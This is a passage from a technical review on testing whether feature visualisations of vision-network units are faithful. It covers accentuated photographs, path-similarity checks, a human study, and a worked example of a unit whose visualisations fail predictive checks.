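where $a$ is the unit's activation, $h$ the list of activations in an early layer and $T$ a random crop with added noise. Each step averages over 16 such transformations and applies the same ones to both images. The penalty keeps the image close to the photograph as the network represents it. Measuring the distance in pixels instead left faint patterns all over the picture, and measuring it in a late layer allowed new objects to appear.

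The paper applied a version of the path check to 1,751 accentuated photographs from 50 classes, again in GoogLeNet. It compared each one with other photographs of its class, excluding the one it was made from. With a moderate penalty, the accentuated photographs were more similar to real photographs of the class than those were to each other. Without the penalty, their path became more like that of ordinary feature visualisations. A very strong penalty preserved similarity in early layers but reduced it in later ones.

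Some of this success comes from the design, because the search starts with a correctly classified photograph and stays close to it in an early layer. A similarity above that between real photographs of the same class isn't extra evidence of faithfulness either, because an image can reach it just by being typical of the class. For example, if every pair of photographs in a class has a correlation of 0.25, the average of many of their standardised activation lists has a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.25}$, or 0.5, with each photograph.

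The starting photograph can also mislead the viewer. When the paper accentuated a photograph of an iguana towards "school bus", the picture changed a great deal, and a viewer might conclude that the network had found something bus-like in the iguana. The paper therefore adds a mask that shows changes only where the original photograph activated the unit strongly compared with many other photographs. Some of the set's diversity also comes from the starting images, as it did with the averaged photographs that Nguyen and colleagues started from, so $D$ for the accentuated set is informative only when compared with $D$ for the originals.

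#### The human test of accentuation

The paper tested whether accentuation helps people understand why a unit responds to a particular photograph. The test used 50 units from a middle layer. Each unit was paired with an image patch that activated it strongly but that the network represented very differently from the unit's top exemplar. Participants then chose between two new patches. The network represented both as similar to the original patch, but only one activated the unit. About 98 people took part in each condition.

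| Explanation shown | Mean accuracy | Standard error | Units on which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 5.05 | 17 |
| Top natural exemplar | 55.9% | 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuated image | 58.4% | 4.98 | 22 |

The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation ($p = 0.021$). But the gap between accentuation and exemplars is only 2.5 points, which seems too small to be significant if the standard errors describe variation between units. A test that treats people rather than units as the sample could give such a $p$-value. In that case, the advantage may be real for these 50 units, but there is little evidence that it would hold for another 50.

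The exemplar was also at a disadvantage because the patch it was used to explain had been selected for being unlike it. The test didn't include noise-seeded feature visualisations, so it doesn't show that accentuation is better than those. It does suggest that an image can pass the path check without being very helpful, because people who saw accentuated images were still wrong about four times in ten.

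### Pairing a score with checks of faithfulness

A study that reports diversity or coherence could add three measurements that involve the unit. The simplest is the unit's mean activation on the visualisations divided by its mean activation on the natural exemplars. A ratio well below 1 means that the images miss much of what drives the unit. A ratio far above 1, such as the tenfold one that Borowski and colleagues found in GoogLeNet, means that the images push activation beyond the range that photographs produce. Even a good ratio is weak evidence about the unit's usual activity. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features of diffusion models, found that the strongest visualisation of one feature came from a stage of image generation where the feature was less often active.

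The path check can be extended to hidden units by replacing the class photographs with the unit's natural exemplars and using other units' exemplars for the lower baseline. The comparison should cover only the layers before the unit and, for a polysemantic unit, should be made within each cluster of exemplars, because mixing unrelated exemplars would lower $\rho_{\text{same}}$. VITAL matches activations directly, so a fair check would use blocks and photographs left out of the matching. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of ResNet50 was enough for good images, which leaves the blocks in between for the check.

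Correlation alone can miss a change in strength. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines a similar problem in attribution maps, where an altered image may produce the right output by an unusual route. It measures cosine similarity, which reflects which directions are active, and mean squared error, which also reflects how strongly they are active. It diagnoses a changed route only when a large deviation comes with other signs, such as the target class appearing when the starting image is completely black.

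The most direct check is whether the visualisations predict the unit's response to photographs that played no part in making them. For a photograph $q$ and visualisations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a simple prediction is

$$\hat{a}(q) = \max_i \operatorname{sim}(q, x_i),$$

where sim is a similarity such as DreamSim's. Like the rule that Klindt and colleagues compared with people's choices, this uses only the closest match. The researcher then correlates the predictions with the unit's real activations on several hundred photographs from its whole range. Repeating this with another unit's images gives a baseline and would expose the naming error between units 12 and 80. Repeating it with natural exemplars shows how well the judge can predict this unit at all.

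#### A unit that fails the checks

Suppose a learned generator produces ten visualisations for a hidden unit, each showing a different, clearly drawn bird, but the unit's natural exemplars mostly show woven baskets.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean distance between the images | 0.50 (0.55 between images for different units) |
| Mean objectness | 0.86 |
| Activation relative to natural exemplars | 1.3 |
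| Scaled path similarity in a middle layer | 0.10 |
| Correlation of predicted and real activations, using the visualisations | 0.04 |
| The same correlation, using natural exemplars | 0.55 |

The set scores very well on diversity and objectness, and the birds activate the unit more strongly than the baskets do. The correlation is 0.35 between exemplars of the same unit, 0.15 between exemplars of different units and 0.17 between visualisations and exemplars, so the path similarity is (0.17 − 0.15)/(0.35 − 0.15) = 0.1. This low similarity wouldn't by itself show that the visualisations misrepresent the unit, because birds and baskets differ in many ways that may not affect it.

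The judge's failed predictions are stronger evidence that the images misrepresent the unit. From the images, the judge expects photographs of birds to activate the unit and photographs of baskets not to, but the real activations show no such pattern. It predicts the same unit's activations fairly well from exemplars, so the judge isn't the main problem. If photographs of birds hardly activate the unit, the images are also poor evidence that it is polysemantic.

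As with the windmill-and-dog unit, the next step would be to test whether the unit responds to a simpler feature that birds and baskets might share, such as crossing lines, by showing it small patches of feathers from the visualisations. If the patches activate it as strongly as whole birds do, the generator may have added the rest of the bird. If the set had failed only the path check but predicted the held-out photographs well, it would still help predict what activates the unit, but it would not be evidence of how the network computes the response.
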